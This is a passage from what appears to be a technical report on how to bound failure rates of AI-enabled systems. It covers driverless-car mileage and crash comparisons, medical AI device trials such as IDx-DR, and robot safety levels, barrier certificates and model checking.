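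Changing the statistical method helps less than one might expect. A sequential test checks the record continuously and stops once the data clearly favour one of two failure rates. At 99% confidence, it can require less distance than the ordinary minimum only if the engineers accept a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that has the lower of the two rates. Its main advantage is that they can continue after a failure without invalidating the test. In a Bayesian analysis, the Jeffreys prior again shortens the failure-free test, by about a third at 95% belief, but no extra evidence supports the reduction. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn expert knowledge into a better one.

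More promising methods count events that come before a failure. An emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it has wrongly predicted a collision, and wrong predictions are more common than needless braking. Engineers can measure how often wrong predictions occur and multiply that rate by the chance that one leads to braking. But estimating that chance also requires data, and if the data come from an earlier model, the engineers must show that the new model makes the same kinds of wrong predictions.

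Near misses are another kind of early event. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest approaches in a driving record and extends it to the point of collision. In one line of research, this method required far less driving than a failure-free test and gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. But the estimated rate depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness, so an engineer could get a lower rate just by choosing another measure.

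Test drivers can also seek out difficult roads. Engineers then have to give less weight to situations that were more common in the test than in ordinary driving, so that the results give the rate for normal use. If snow was five times as common in the test, each result in snow counts for a fifth. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this for road tests of whole vehicles, partly because so many features of a route may matter.

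Simulation and staged scenarios replace much of the road driving. Replaying old recordings works well when only the software has changed, but a new or relocated sensor would have recorded something different. Scenario test results don't translate directly into a mileage, and Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed figure for what share of possible scenarios a test must cover. Determining which scenarios occur and how often also requires road data.

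### Mileage and crash records

The best-known calculation of the driving required is the RAND Corporation's *Driving to safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles it would take to show that automated vehicles are about as safe as human drivers. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) recounts that the answer was tens of millions of miles or more without an accident, which many people considered infeasible. The distance depends on the outcome measured. For deaths, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one per 100 million miles requires about 300 million miles without a death.

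Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 56.7 million miles by January 2025, a distance that once seemed out of reach. Kusano and colleagues (2025), cited by Popov, compared its crash rates over that distance with human benchmarks, by type of crash. The distance is still too short to show that its death rate is as low as that of human drivers. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A record with no deaths would give an upper bound of 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate.

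Comparisons therefore rely mainly on more frequent outcomes, such as injuries or airbag deployments, and the formula for failure-free driving doesn't apply to them. Over about a year to mid-2022, the US road safety regulator recorded 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. The useful result is the ratio of automated to human crashes over the same miles, with an interval. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 injury crashes and the automated vehicles had 4. That is 80% fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 95% fewer. With 40 crashes against 200, the interval narrows to 73% to 86% fewer. Splitting crashes by type makes each count smaller and each interval wider.

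These intervals treat the human benchmark as exact. If human drivers would have had 10 crashes on those roads instead of 20, the same 4 robotaxi crashes are only a 60% reduction, and the interval now includes zero reduction. The benchmark can be wrong because human drivers don't report every minor crash, or because the comparison group drove on other roads, at other times or in older cars. More robotaxi miles narrow the interval but don't correct these errors. A deployer who relies on such a comparison should check whether the conclusion would still hold if the benchmark changed by a plausible amount.

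A lower rate of injury crashes is also weak evidence about deaths unless the proportion of crashes that are fatal is similar for both kinds of driver. An automated vehicle might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still fail badly in a rare situation. The assumption that the proportions are similar has the same role as the three probabilities in the Annex C formula, and it needs its own evidence.

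### One rate for many kinds of road

Popov objects to mileage arguments mainly because they usually assume the same accident rate for every mile, whatever the conditions. Supporters of a single rate may reply that the test miles were typical of future use, which Popov regards as a strong assumption that is hard to justify and harder to enforce. A pessimistic prior, as used in conservative Bayesian studies of vehicles, does not remove the problem if the model still has only one rate.

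An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions it is designed to drive in. A safety claim covers only that domain, which Popov's example divides into five kinds of conditions.

Separate rates for each condition can also be used to estimate an individual car's risk, which may differ from the fleet average. The 500 accident-free miles in that example came from five identical cars. One drove 7 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous conditions and another drove 45. If each car keeps the same mix of conditions, Popov's updated rates imply about 0.0018 accidents per mile for the first and 0.0032 for the second, compared with a fleet average of about 0.0025. A manufacturer might reasonably use the average, but an insurer or a city would want the figure for its own roads.

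*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) provides a real example of variation within one system. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise to the camera images of an AI driving model and measured how far its planned path strayed from the correct one. They allowed its average error to grow by 15%. Over all scenes together, the model stayed within this limit up to a noise level of 50. In four of the six well-sampled kinds of scene, it did so up to 70, the highest level tested. In seven clips that required precise steering, it stayed within the limit only up to 30, although seven clips are too few to be conclusive. Tolerance of noise also didn't predict how severe the failures were. Scenes with stop signals tolerated more noise than simple lane keeping, but a larger share of their failures were severe.

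The same difficulty affects a vehicle's components. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, note that a statistical example in ISO 21448 assumes one environment and gives no guidance for others. They tested networks that detect cars from laser scans and reject detections with high uncertainty. They set the rejection threshold on one kind of data, such as nearby cars or clear weather, to keep wrong detections below a limit. They then applied the same threshold to data with distant cars or rain.

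When Patel and Jung counted every scan as an independent trial, some thresholds clearly broke the limit in the new conditions. But successive scans from one drive show much the same scene, so they aren't independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of two widely used datasets contained enough recordings to show whether any of the target limits held. Some thresholds that met the limit in the scan-by-scan analysis did so by also rejecting most of the correct detections, which would leave the vehicle unaware of many real cars. Patel and Jung conclude that meeting a target in one condition is evidence for another condition only after a test in that other condition.

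### What vehicle approval requires

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle models before sale and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

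The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect in late January 2027.

Both texts centre on a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules apply from the level of automation at which the driver may look away but must take over on request. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Authorities may inspect this evidence and, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their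 safety.

None of these accounts mentions a numerical limit on risk. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply this comparison, and could use crash statistics, a model of good driving behaviour, or both.

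Comparing the system with a competent and careful driver is stricter than comparing it with average traffic, but harder to quantify, because nobody collects crash statistics for such drivers alone. A manufacturer who starts from general traffic data has to estimate how many crashes a competent and careful driver would have avoided. If average drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a careful driver would have avoided half of them, the criterion is one per 2 million miles and the required failure-free distance doubles. Two manufacturers could make different estimates and both have a defensible safety case.

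EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It sets performance requirements and tests, and requires the manufacturer to demonstrate in its documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

ISO 21448 becomes part of the approval process through other rules. Putze and colleagues note that an earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and that German law accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The standard permits qualitative judgement throughout, so compliance does not show that anyone has calculated a bound. A deployer who needs one, for instance to set insurance premiums or compare two suppliers, has to ask for the acceptance criterion, the hours driven and the test conditions.

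## Testing a device against a performance goal: medical devices

Medical device trials often test a device against a performance goal. The manufacturer sets this level of performance before the trial, often after discussion with the regulator. The device passes if the lower confidence limit of its measured performance is above the goal.

A diagnostic device usually has two performance goals, one for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the device detects) and one for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). A lower limit of 80% on sensitivity is the same as an upper bound of 20% on the rate of missed cases.

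A measured value, or point estimate, above the goal is not enough, because luck can lift it there. Suppose the goal for sensitivity is 75% and 198 people in the trial have the disease. A device with a true sensitivity of 75% has about an even chance of a point estimate above the goal. To get its lower limit above the goal at 97.5% confidence, it has to detect the disease in at least 161 of them, or 81%, which a device with that true sensitivity would do in only about 2% of trials. The required margin shrinks as the trial grows. With 2,000 people who have the disease, detecting 77% would be enough.

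### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but many people with diabetes skip their regular eye examinations. IDx-DR is an AI system that screens for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, using photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. No specialist checks its result. In 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

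*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures, and three expert readers at an independent centre decided by majority who had more than mild disease. An outside company held the software throughout the trial so that the manufacturer could not alter it.

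Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them. It correctly gave negative results for 556 of the other 621. The percentages below come from the trial's statistical model, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated directly from these counts.

| | Result, with 95% interval | Level the lower limit had to exceed | Higher level named in the paper |
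| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The trial's test used a one-sided 97.5% limit, which is the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval. The lower limits for sensitivity and specificity both exceeded the levels in the test, so the device passed. The lower limit for specificity also exceeded the higher level, but for sensitivity only the point estimate did.

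The trial did not show that IDx-DR's sensitivity is above 85%, although Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded all its endpoints and give 85% as the endpoint for sensitivity. In their statistical plan, 85% is the alternative hypothesis, the performance they assumed when they calculated how many patients to enrol. They say that it also reflected regulatory requirements. A system with a true sensitivity of 83% would detect 173 or more of 198 patients about 6% of the time. To bring the lower limit above 85%, IDx-DR would have had to detect at least 179.

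The result also depends on how the analysis treats missing data. Forty participants had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results for the worst case, in which the system was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which is below 85%, but the lower limit was 76.7%, still above 75%.

Another 33 people had an expert grading but no usable AI result, because the system rejected their photographs. Ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would give a sensitivity of 83%, with a lower limit of about 77%. Counting them this way is harsh if the clinic refers everyone whose photographs are rejected, but fair if it sends them home.

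The measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and 101 of the 198 cases came from this group. The analysis corrected specificity for this change in recruitment, but not sensitivity. The system detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, so its overall sensitivity would probably be lower in a population with milder cases.

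An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the better reference photographs in the trial and partly to the inexperienced staff who took the system's pictures. A lower limit calculated from the laboratory data could have been very close to 97% and still far above the system's sensitivity in a clinic.

### Later clearances

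AEYE-DS, a similar system, had goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. According to the 2022 FDA summary republished by Innolitics, it detected 53 of 57 people with the disease, which gives a lower limit of 83.3% for sensitivity. With one more missed case, the lower limit would have been about 81%, and the device would have fallen short of its sensitivity goal.

The same trial tested a mode that uses two photographs of each eye instead of one. Its specificity was 88.6%, above the goal, but the lower limit was 85.2%, below it. The device therefore did not meet the goal in this mode, yet the FDA cleared it with instructions that permit both modes. The manufacturer argued that lower specificity only causes some unnecessary referrals and that the device would not miss people with the disease. The first point is reasonable, but the second is wrong because the device's sensitivity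 was 94.7%, so it missed 3 of the 57 people with the disease.

Goals can also be quite low. On 11 September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that notifies people of possible hypertension (FDA, 2025). The goals were 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. In a trial summarized by PMDA, Japan's regulator for medicines and devices, people wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a cuff. Sensitivity was 41.3% (interval 37.3% to 45.4%) and specificity was 92.2% (interval 90.6% to 93.6%). Each lower limit exceeds its goal.

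The feature therefore passed while missing more than half of the people with hypertension. Of the 1,516 participants who received no notification, 331 (22%) had it. A low goal may be reasonable for a feature that runs in the background on a watch people already own. But someone who hears only that the feature met its goals could easily take the absence of a notification as a sign that they don't have hypertension. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* raises this concern.

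Some goals don't concern error rates directly. In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc tool that flags eleven conditions on CT scans so that radiologists read those scans sooner. The summary republished by Innolitics (2026) gives a goal of 0.95 for the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool scores a random scan with the condition higher than a random scan without it. The lower limits for all eleven conditions exceeded 0.95, and the lowest was 0.952, for small bowel obstruction. AUC measures how well the tool ranks scans, but the number of cases it misses also depends on the score at which it flags a scan.

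There may also be no fixed goal. In March 2026, the FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise, which flags possible strokes on brain scans (FDA, 2026). The manufacturer's summary describes 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as a "typical, but not prescriptive" bar for such tools. It reports results at ten settings that trade sensitivity against specificity. At eight settings, the lower limits for both are above 80%. At the ninth, the point estimate for sensitivity is above 80% but its lower limit is not, and at the tenth, the point estimate is 78.1%. The summary also compares the tool with an earlier device that had a sensitivity of 63.5%, because this type of clearance requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

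### Reliability at a stated confidence

Makers of physical devices often state results in the form "95% reliable at 95% confidence". The first figure means that at least 95% of units work, and the second is the confidence level of the test behind that claim. A test of 59 units with no failures is enough under the zero-failure formula, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

| Reliability, at 95% confidence | Units needed with no failures | Units needed with one failure |
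| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.999% | about 299,600 | about 474,400 |

The figures in the right-hand column apply only if the manufacturer decides before the test to allow one failure. The units must also represent what customers will receive. If all 59 come from one production batch, they provide little evidence about a batch made next year with a different supplier's springs.

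The last row matches FDA's recommendation for emergency-use injectors, which deliver drugs for severe allergic reactions, opioid overdoses and other emergencies. The user may have only one chance to inject the drug, and nobody can try out a single-use injector beforehand. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) recommends that makers specify 99.999% reliability for successful injection, with 95% confidence.

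The FDA chose one in 100,000 partly because recent applications had shown that makers could achieve it. The agency considered a failure rate of one in 10,000 too dangerous and likely to lead to recalls. It thought that requiring less than one in a million could delay products or cause drug shortages.

The document describes the target as equivalent to one failure in 100,000 injections, but a device would have to be much more reliable than that to be likely to pass a direct test of the target. To have a 95% chance of completing 299,600 test injections without a failure, it would need a true failure rate of about one in six million.

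The recommendation has never been binding. In March 2026, the FDA still listed the 2020 text as a draft, "not for implementation". The draft allows manufacturers to propose other specifications, for instance for a drug that meets an urgent unmet need. Even so, Motruk and Blazei (2021) report in *Understanding Your Process Reliability* that the FDA had asked some manufacturers to demonstrate this reliability, even for products already on sale.

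### Evidence in place of 299,600 injectors

The draft describes an approach that uses a fault tree and does not require 299,600 test injections. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and works down to its possible causes. Here the top of the tree is failure to inject. Below it might be a needle that doesn't extend, and below that a weak spring or a jammed part. The maker provides probability data for each basic cause and checks whether causes that the calculation treats as independent could occur together.

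For many of these causes, engineers can measure a quantity instead of counting failures. The draft recommends statistical tolerance intervals, which estimate a range that contains a stated share of all units at a stated confidence. The limit of the range is the average plus k standard deviations, where k depends on the sample size, the share and the confidence level.

Suppose 60 injectors need an average force of 20 newtons to activate, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the forces follow a normal distribution, k is about 5.1 for a share of 99.999% at 95% confidence, so the limit is 20 + 5.1 × 1.5, or about 28 newtons. If the design allows up to 30 newtons, 60 injectors support a claim about activation force that would otherwise take 299,600. If activation force is one of several possible causes of failure, it can use only part of the total failure allowance, which makes k larger.

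Most of this saving comes from assuming a normal distribution. The claim concerns forces 4.3 standard deviations above the average, but the largest of 60 measurements is typically only about 2.3 above it. If one injector in 10,000 has a defective spring and fails, the true failure rate is at least ten times the target, yet a sample of 60 has less than a 1% chance of including such an injector. Relying on the smaller test therefore requires separate evidence that the factory does not produce rare defects, and the draft calls for makers to link each basic cause to controls on design or manufacturing.

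The draft contains two other safeguards. Makers should base the acceptable range for each measurement on what patients need, and not widen it to meet the target. They should also test finished injectors after exposing them to conditions such as ageing, vibration, drops and extreme temperatures, because the claim has to hold until the expiry date.

Even a sound demonstration covers only the injector's mechanical function. The draft leaves human factors to other guidance, so the 99.999% figure does not account for users' mistakes, such as holding the injector the wrong way round or pulling it out too soon. If 1% of users made such mistakes, user error would cause a thousand times as many failed injections as mechanical failure.

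### Software with no estimated failure probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers the step from failure to harm. It separates the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm:

P(harm) = P1 × P2.

For the injector, the hazardous situation is that it fails in an emergency. The patient may still survive if a second injector is at hand or an ambulance arrives in time. If at most one injection in 100,000 fails (P1) and at most a tenth of those failures lead to serious harm (P2), the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million per use. Engineers can estimate P1 by testing injectors, but estimating P2 requires medical knowledge about untreated patients.

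P1 is hard to estimate for software because manufacturers often have no accepted way to predict how often it will fail. IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, therefore requires them to assume a failure probability of 1 when deciding how strict the development process must be. They then classify the software by the harm its failure could contribute to, taking account of safeguards outside the software. Software is class C if that harm could be death or serious injury, class B if it could be a less serious injury, and class A if the software poses no unacceptable risk. The requirements for design, testing and documentation increase from class A to class C.

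Suppose a faulty program could make an infusion pump deliver a drug too fast. A separate mechanical limiter fails to stop this at most once in 1,000 times, and an overdose causes serious harm at most one time in ten. Assuming that the software fails on every use, the bound on serious harm is

1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per use.

If the manufacturer instead had 2,995 representative tests without a software failure, it could use 0.001 for the software at 95% confidence. The result would be 0.0000001, a thousand times lower.

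The worst-case figure for the software needs no test data and no assumption about which inputs will arrive. But it is the same for a carefully tested program as for a carelessly built one. It also covers only the software. If the limiter shares a power supply with the software and both can fail together, 0.001 is too low a failure probability for the limiter, and the result is no longer conservative.

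Without the limiter, the worst-case bound would be 0.1 per use, which is useless for judging a pump that rarely fails. In such a case, IEC 62304 requires stricter development but doesn't assign a smaller probability. Compliance with the strictest class is therefore evidence of careful development, but it doesn't establish a particular failure rate.

Assuming the worst makes even less sense for the ordinary errors of a diagnostic AI. IDx-DR would be worthless if it were always wrong, and a trial can measure how often it is wrong. Manufacturers therefore combine worst-case assumptions with measurement. The AEYE-DS summary cites both standards for the software and separately reports a clinical trial of its accuracy. The IDx-DR trial did something similar in a single analysis, by calculating an interval from the patients with complete data and then assuming the worst about the 40 without a grading.

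### What a clearance covers

A clearance covers a stated use and population. IDx-DR is cleared for use with one model of camera, in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss or blurred vision, so its lower limits provide little evidence of the device's accuracy in patients with those symptoms.

The claim also does not cover other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had a change in the optic nerve that can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. A clinic that took a negative result to mean the eye was healthy would be relying on something the trial was not designed to test.

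A device needs to be tested again when it is used with a new camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes two further studies of AEYE-DS with a handheld camera. Sensitivity was 92% and 93%, about the same as with the desktop camera. But the studies were smaller, and the lower limits were 79% and 80%, both below the original trial's goal of 82%. One of the two studies also photographed 317 people from the original trial again, so its results are not independent of that trial's.

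Even for the approved use, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. In the first AEYE-DS trial, 12.3% of participants had more than mild disease, and 60% of positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 5% have the disease, only 36% of positive results would be correct.

Annalise Enterprise has an even narrower approved use. It may move a brain scan up the queue for a clinician to read, but clinicians may not use it to rule out a stroke or as the sole basis for a decision. The cases it misses are tolerable only because a clinician still reads those scans, and a hospital that let the device replace the reading would lose that safeguard.

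In July, the FDA (2026) cleared another system, iPredict-DR, under the US regulation for retinal diagnostic software. The regulation requires confidence intervals for every performance measure and bars manufacturers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

### Updates and monitoring

AI developers often want to retrain or adjust their software after a trial, and a new trial and application for every change would be slow. Under FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the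 plan may still need one. FDA's record for the Apple hypertension feature shows that the agency authorised such a plan along with the device.

After an update, the original lower limit no longer applies directly, and a hospital has to rely on the tests in the plan. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some update will pass by chance. If a manufacturer makes ten updates, each with a true sensitivity exactly at the goal, and tests each on new patients at 97.5% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. If the manufacturer reuses the same patients instead, developers may gradually fit the software to them.

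For monitoring after approval, the FDA has a broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it says covers the whole life of a device, from design to deployment and maintenance. The draft is not binding, and in its publication plan the FDA has put the final version on the B-list, for topics it will address as resources permit. Manufacturers are already legally required to report adverse events linked to their devices, and they must review and approve design changes even when the FDA does not.

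Adverse event reports are a poor way to detect a fall in sensitivity. A patient whose retinopathy the software misses gets a negative result, and the damage may not become apparent for years. To measure missed cases, a clinic has to re-examine some of the people the software cleared. In the first AEYE-DS trial, about one negative result in 94 was wrong. At that rate, experts would have to examine about 940 people with negative results to find ten missed cases.

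## Bounding a robot's failure rate from models and limited trials

An industrial robot's emergency stop must meet a limit on how often it may fail. The program that decides where the arm moves usually has no such limit, and a learned program can make dangerous choices even when every part of the robot works. A certificate for the emergency stop is not evidence about those choices, but engineers can bound the risk from them with a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, or with trials.

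### Failure rates of safety functions

A safety function is something a machine's control system does to prevent injury, such as stopping a robot's arm when someone steps through a light curtain (a row of light beams). ISO 13849-1, the international standard for such functions, grades them from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists these ranges in its guide to the standard.

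| Performance level | Fewer than one dangerous failure per | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10,000 hours | Minor, avoidable injury with rare exposure |
| b | 100,000 hours | Most safety functions of very weak robots |
| c | 333,000 hours | Emergency stop of an industrial robot |
| d | 1 million hours | Stop triggered by a light curtain around a robot |
| e | 10 million hours | Guard on a paper-cutting guillotine |

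Designers choose the level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The guillotine needs level e because operators constantly put their hands under a fast blade. ISO (2023) acknowledges that such risk estimates vary because the criteria are subjective.

To show that a function reaches its level, engineers calculate the failure rate from the expected life of the components, the share of failures that self-tests detect and the chance that one cause disables two redundant parts. The result is an average without a confidence level. Some of these calculations assume constant failure rates, as iTeh's *ISO/DTR 13849-3* notes, so they don't suit parts that are wearing out. The hourly failure rate also excludes software faults. IFA explains that the standard requires separate measures against them, much as IEC 62304 does for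 medical software.

At the limit for level d, 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have about four dangerous failures a year in total. A failure hurts someone only if the function is needed before anyone notices the fault.

ISO 10218 applies these levels to industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2011 edition required level d, with redundancy against single faults, for all safety-related control functions. The 2025 edition gives each function a default level, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) describes a draft that also let manufacturers omit the redundant structure if the calculated rate was below 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. An error in the calculation matters more under such a rule, because there may be no second channel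 to compensate for it.

In September 2026, the EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal safety requirements it covers. But the standard is limited to workplaces that exclude the public (ISO, 2025). It does not apply to household, medical or public service robots (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

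### A controller that works as built and chooses badly

ISO 13849-1 covers only the safety-related part of a control system. According to IFA, the rest is usually much larger and handles normal operation. A learned policy is normally in this larger part, for example a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such a model could misread an instruction, or react to an object that isn't there, and move the robot's arm into a person's workspace.

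If a light curtain guards that workspace and the stop works, the arm halts before it reaches anyone. The certified figure then supports the claim that this safeguard will rarely be out of order. It doesn't bound how often the policy makes dangerous movements, or cover hazards the light curtain can't detect. For example, if the robot stacks a heavy box badly, the light curtain won't trigger a stop, and the box may fall on someone an hour later.

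In a humanoid robot, the control policy is part of the safety function. A conventional arm becomes safe when a switch cuts its power, but a walking robot without power falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a work cell at Siemens in which a light curtain and a certified controller order a humanoid to stop. The robot must then use its own control policy to keep its balance. In a reference design for ordinary machines, detecting the need to stop and issuing the command together account for about 6 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid's response to the command has no established failure rate, so the complete stop has no performance level.

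The missing figure could easily be the largest. If the light curtain triggered one stop an hour and the robot fell in one of every 10,000 stops, it would fall 100,000 times per billion hours. Ding and colleagues mention a neural monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely, but they distinguish its probabilistic output from a guarantee that an authority could certify.

Rueß and Burton (2022) explain in *Safe AI* that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, and a well-defined setting, but a learned controller may operate without any of these.

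### Barrier certificates

Engineers with a model of how a robot moves can sometimes calculate a bound on its chance of reaching a dangerous state within a fixed time. One tool for this is a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state of the robot a danger score. It must meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

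The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

B(start) + c × T.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives down the middle of an aisle. Each step adds a random sideways error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the robot hits a shelf if it drifts 50 cm from the centre. Let the score B(x) = x²/2,500, where x is the robot's distance from the centre in centimetres. The score is 0 at the centre and 1 at the shelf. Each step raises the expected score by 1/2,500, or 0.0004. Over 100 steps from the centre, the chance of hitting a shelf is therefore at most 4%, so the chance of staying safe is at least 96%.

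To see why, we can add 0.0004 to the current score for each remaining step, and stop updating the total if the robot hits a shelf. The total starts at 0.04 and does not rise on average. Because it is also never negative, if it had more than a 4% chance of reaching 1, its average would exceed 0.04.

The 4% bound can be very loose. If the sideways errors are independent and normally distributed, the true chance of hitting a shelf is about one in a million. But the calculation used only the errors' average and standard deviation, which would be the same for a robot that drives perfectly except for a 50 cm slip once in 2,500 steps. That robot has a 3.9% chance of hitting a shelf, so the bound can't be made much lower without evidence that large slips don't happen.

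The argument also works for a learned controller if engineers can verify the third condition for every safe state, which is hard when the controller is a large neural network. A related tool, the control barrier function, restricts a robot's commands as it runs. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies it to the limits in that standard. Both tools depend on a correct model of the robot's motion.

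### Model checking a car that brakes by camera

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the chance of staying safe in a model with a finite number of states. It works backwards. With no steps left, the chance is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. With k steps left, the chance in a safe state s is

safe(s, k) = Σ P(s → s′) × safe(s′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. If engineers know each transition probability only to within a range, the program uses the worst permitted values at each step, which gives a lower bound on safety.

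*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car uses a neural network, YOLO11, to detect the obstacle in camera images. If the network detects it, the car brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Otherwise the car doesn't brake. The car is safe if it stops more than 5 metres away.

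The car's motion follows from simple equations, but nobody has equations for when the network will miss an obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore estimate the network's detection rate from test images. They divide the possible distances into bins, count how often the network detects the obstacle in each bin, and calculate an exact confidence interval for each bin's detection rate. To be 95% confident in 20 intervals at once, they would calculate each at 99.75%, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%.

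This interval covers the average detection rate in a bin, but the rate also changes with distance inside the bin. To allow for that, the method fits a smooth curve to all the data, measures how much the curve changes across the bin, and widens the interval by that amount at both ends. In the simulated test case, the detection rate rises from 50% at 35 metres to 73% at 25 metres, so a single bin for that stretch would need 23 percentage points of widening at each end. A bin from 35 to 34 metres would need only 2.5 points, but it would contain about a tenth as many images, so its confidence interval would start out wider.

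A simplified calculation shows the effect on the final bound. Suppose the network detects the obstacle in 90 of 100 images in each of 20 bins, and the car crashes only if the network misses the obstacle in three bins in a row. The raw estimate of the crash probability is 0.1³, or 0.1%. At 99.75% confidence, the detection rate in each bin could be as low as 77.8%. Widening by 5 points lowers this to 72.8%, which raises the bound on the crash probability to 0.272³, or 2%. Ten times as many images would reduce the bound to about 0.6%, but further reductions would soon require smaller bins.

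The paper's theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the whole system's true probability of avoiding a collision lies inside the calculated interval. The guarantee holds only if the motion model includes everything the car could do and the widening is at least as large as the real change within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the second assumption largely held in their experiments and leave its theory to future work. Their model also makes the chance of detection depend only on the car's current state. In the simplified calculation, glare that hid the obstacle in all three bins could raise the chance of a crash from 0.1% to 10%.

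In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. This puts its chance of staying safe at about 34%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 38%. The method's interval contained that whole range for the bin widths tested. Without the widening step, it did so only for small bins. An earlier method that used raw detection rates never produced an interval containing the true figure.

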